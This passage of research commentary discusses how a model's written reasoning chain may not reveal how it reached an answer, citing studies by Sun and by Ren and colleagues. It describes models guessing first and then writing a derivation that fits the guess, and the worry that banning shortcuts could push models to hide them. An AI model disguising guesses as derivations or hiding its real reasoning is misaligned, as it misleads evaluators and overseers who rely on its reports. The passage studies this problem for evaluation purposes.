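A judge that understands every step of a reasoning chain could still mistake the cause of a failure, because the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. The model may guess first and then write a derivation that leads to the guess, or it may carry out a step without writing it down. Sun and colleagues raise this problem about their own analysis of how models grade. For some closed models, they had only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit even more. Partly for this reason, they also tested the effect of changing the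 answer inside open models.

The same problem limits any count of shortcuts. One model in the study by Ren and colleagues wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer, so it was obviously guessing. Another model could present the same guess as a derivation. Ren and colleagues let models decline a problem partly because they feared that banning shortcuts would otherwise encourage models to hide them.
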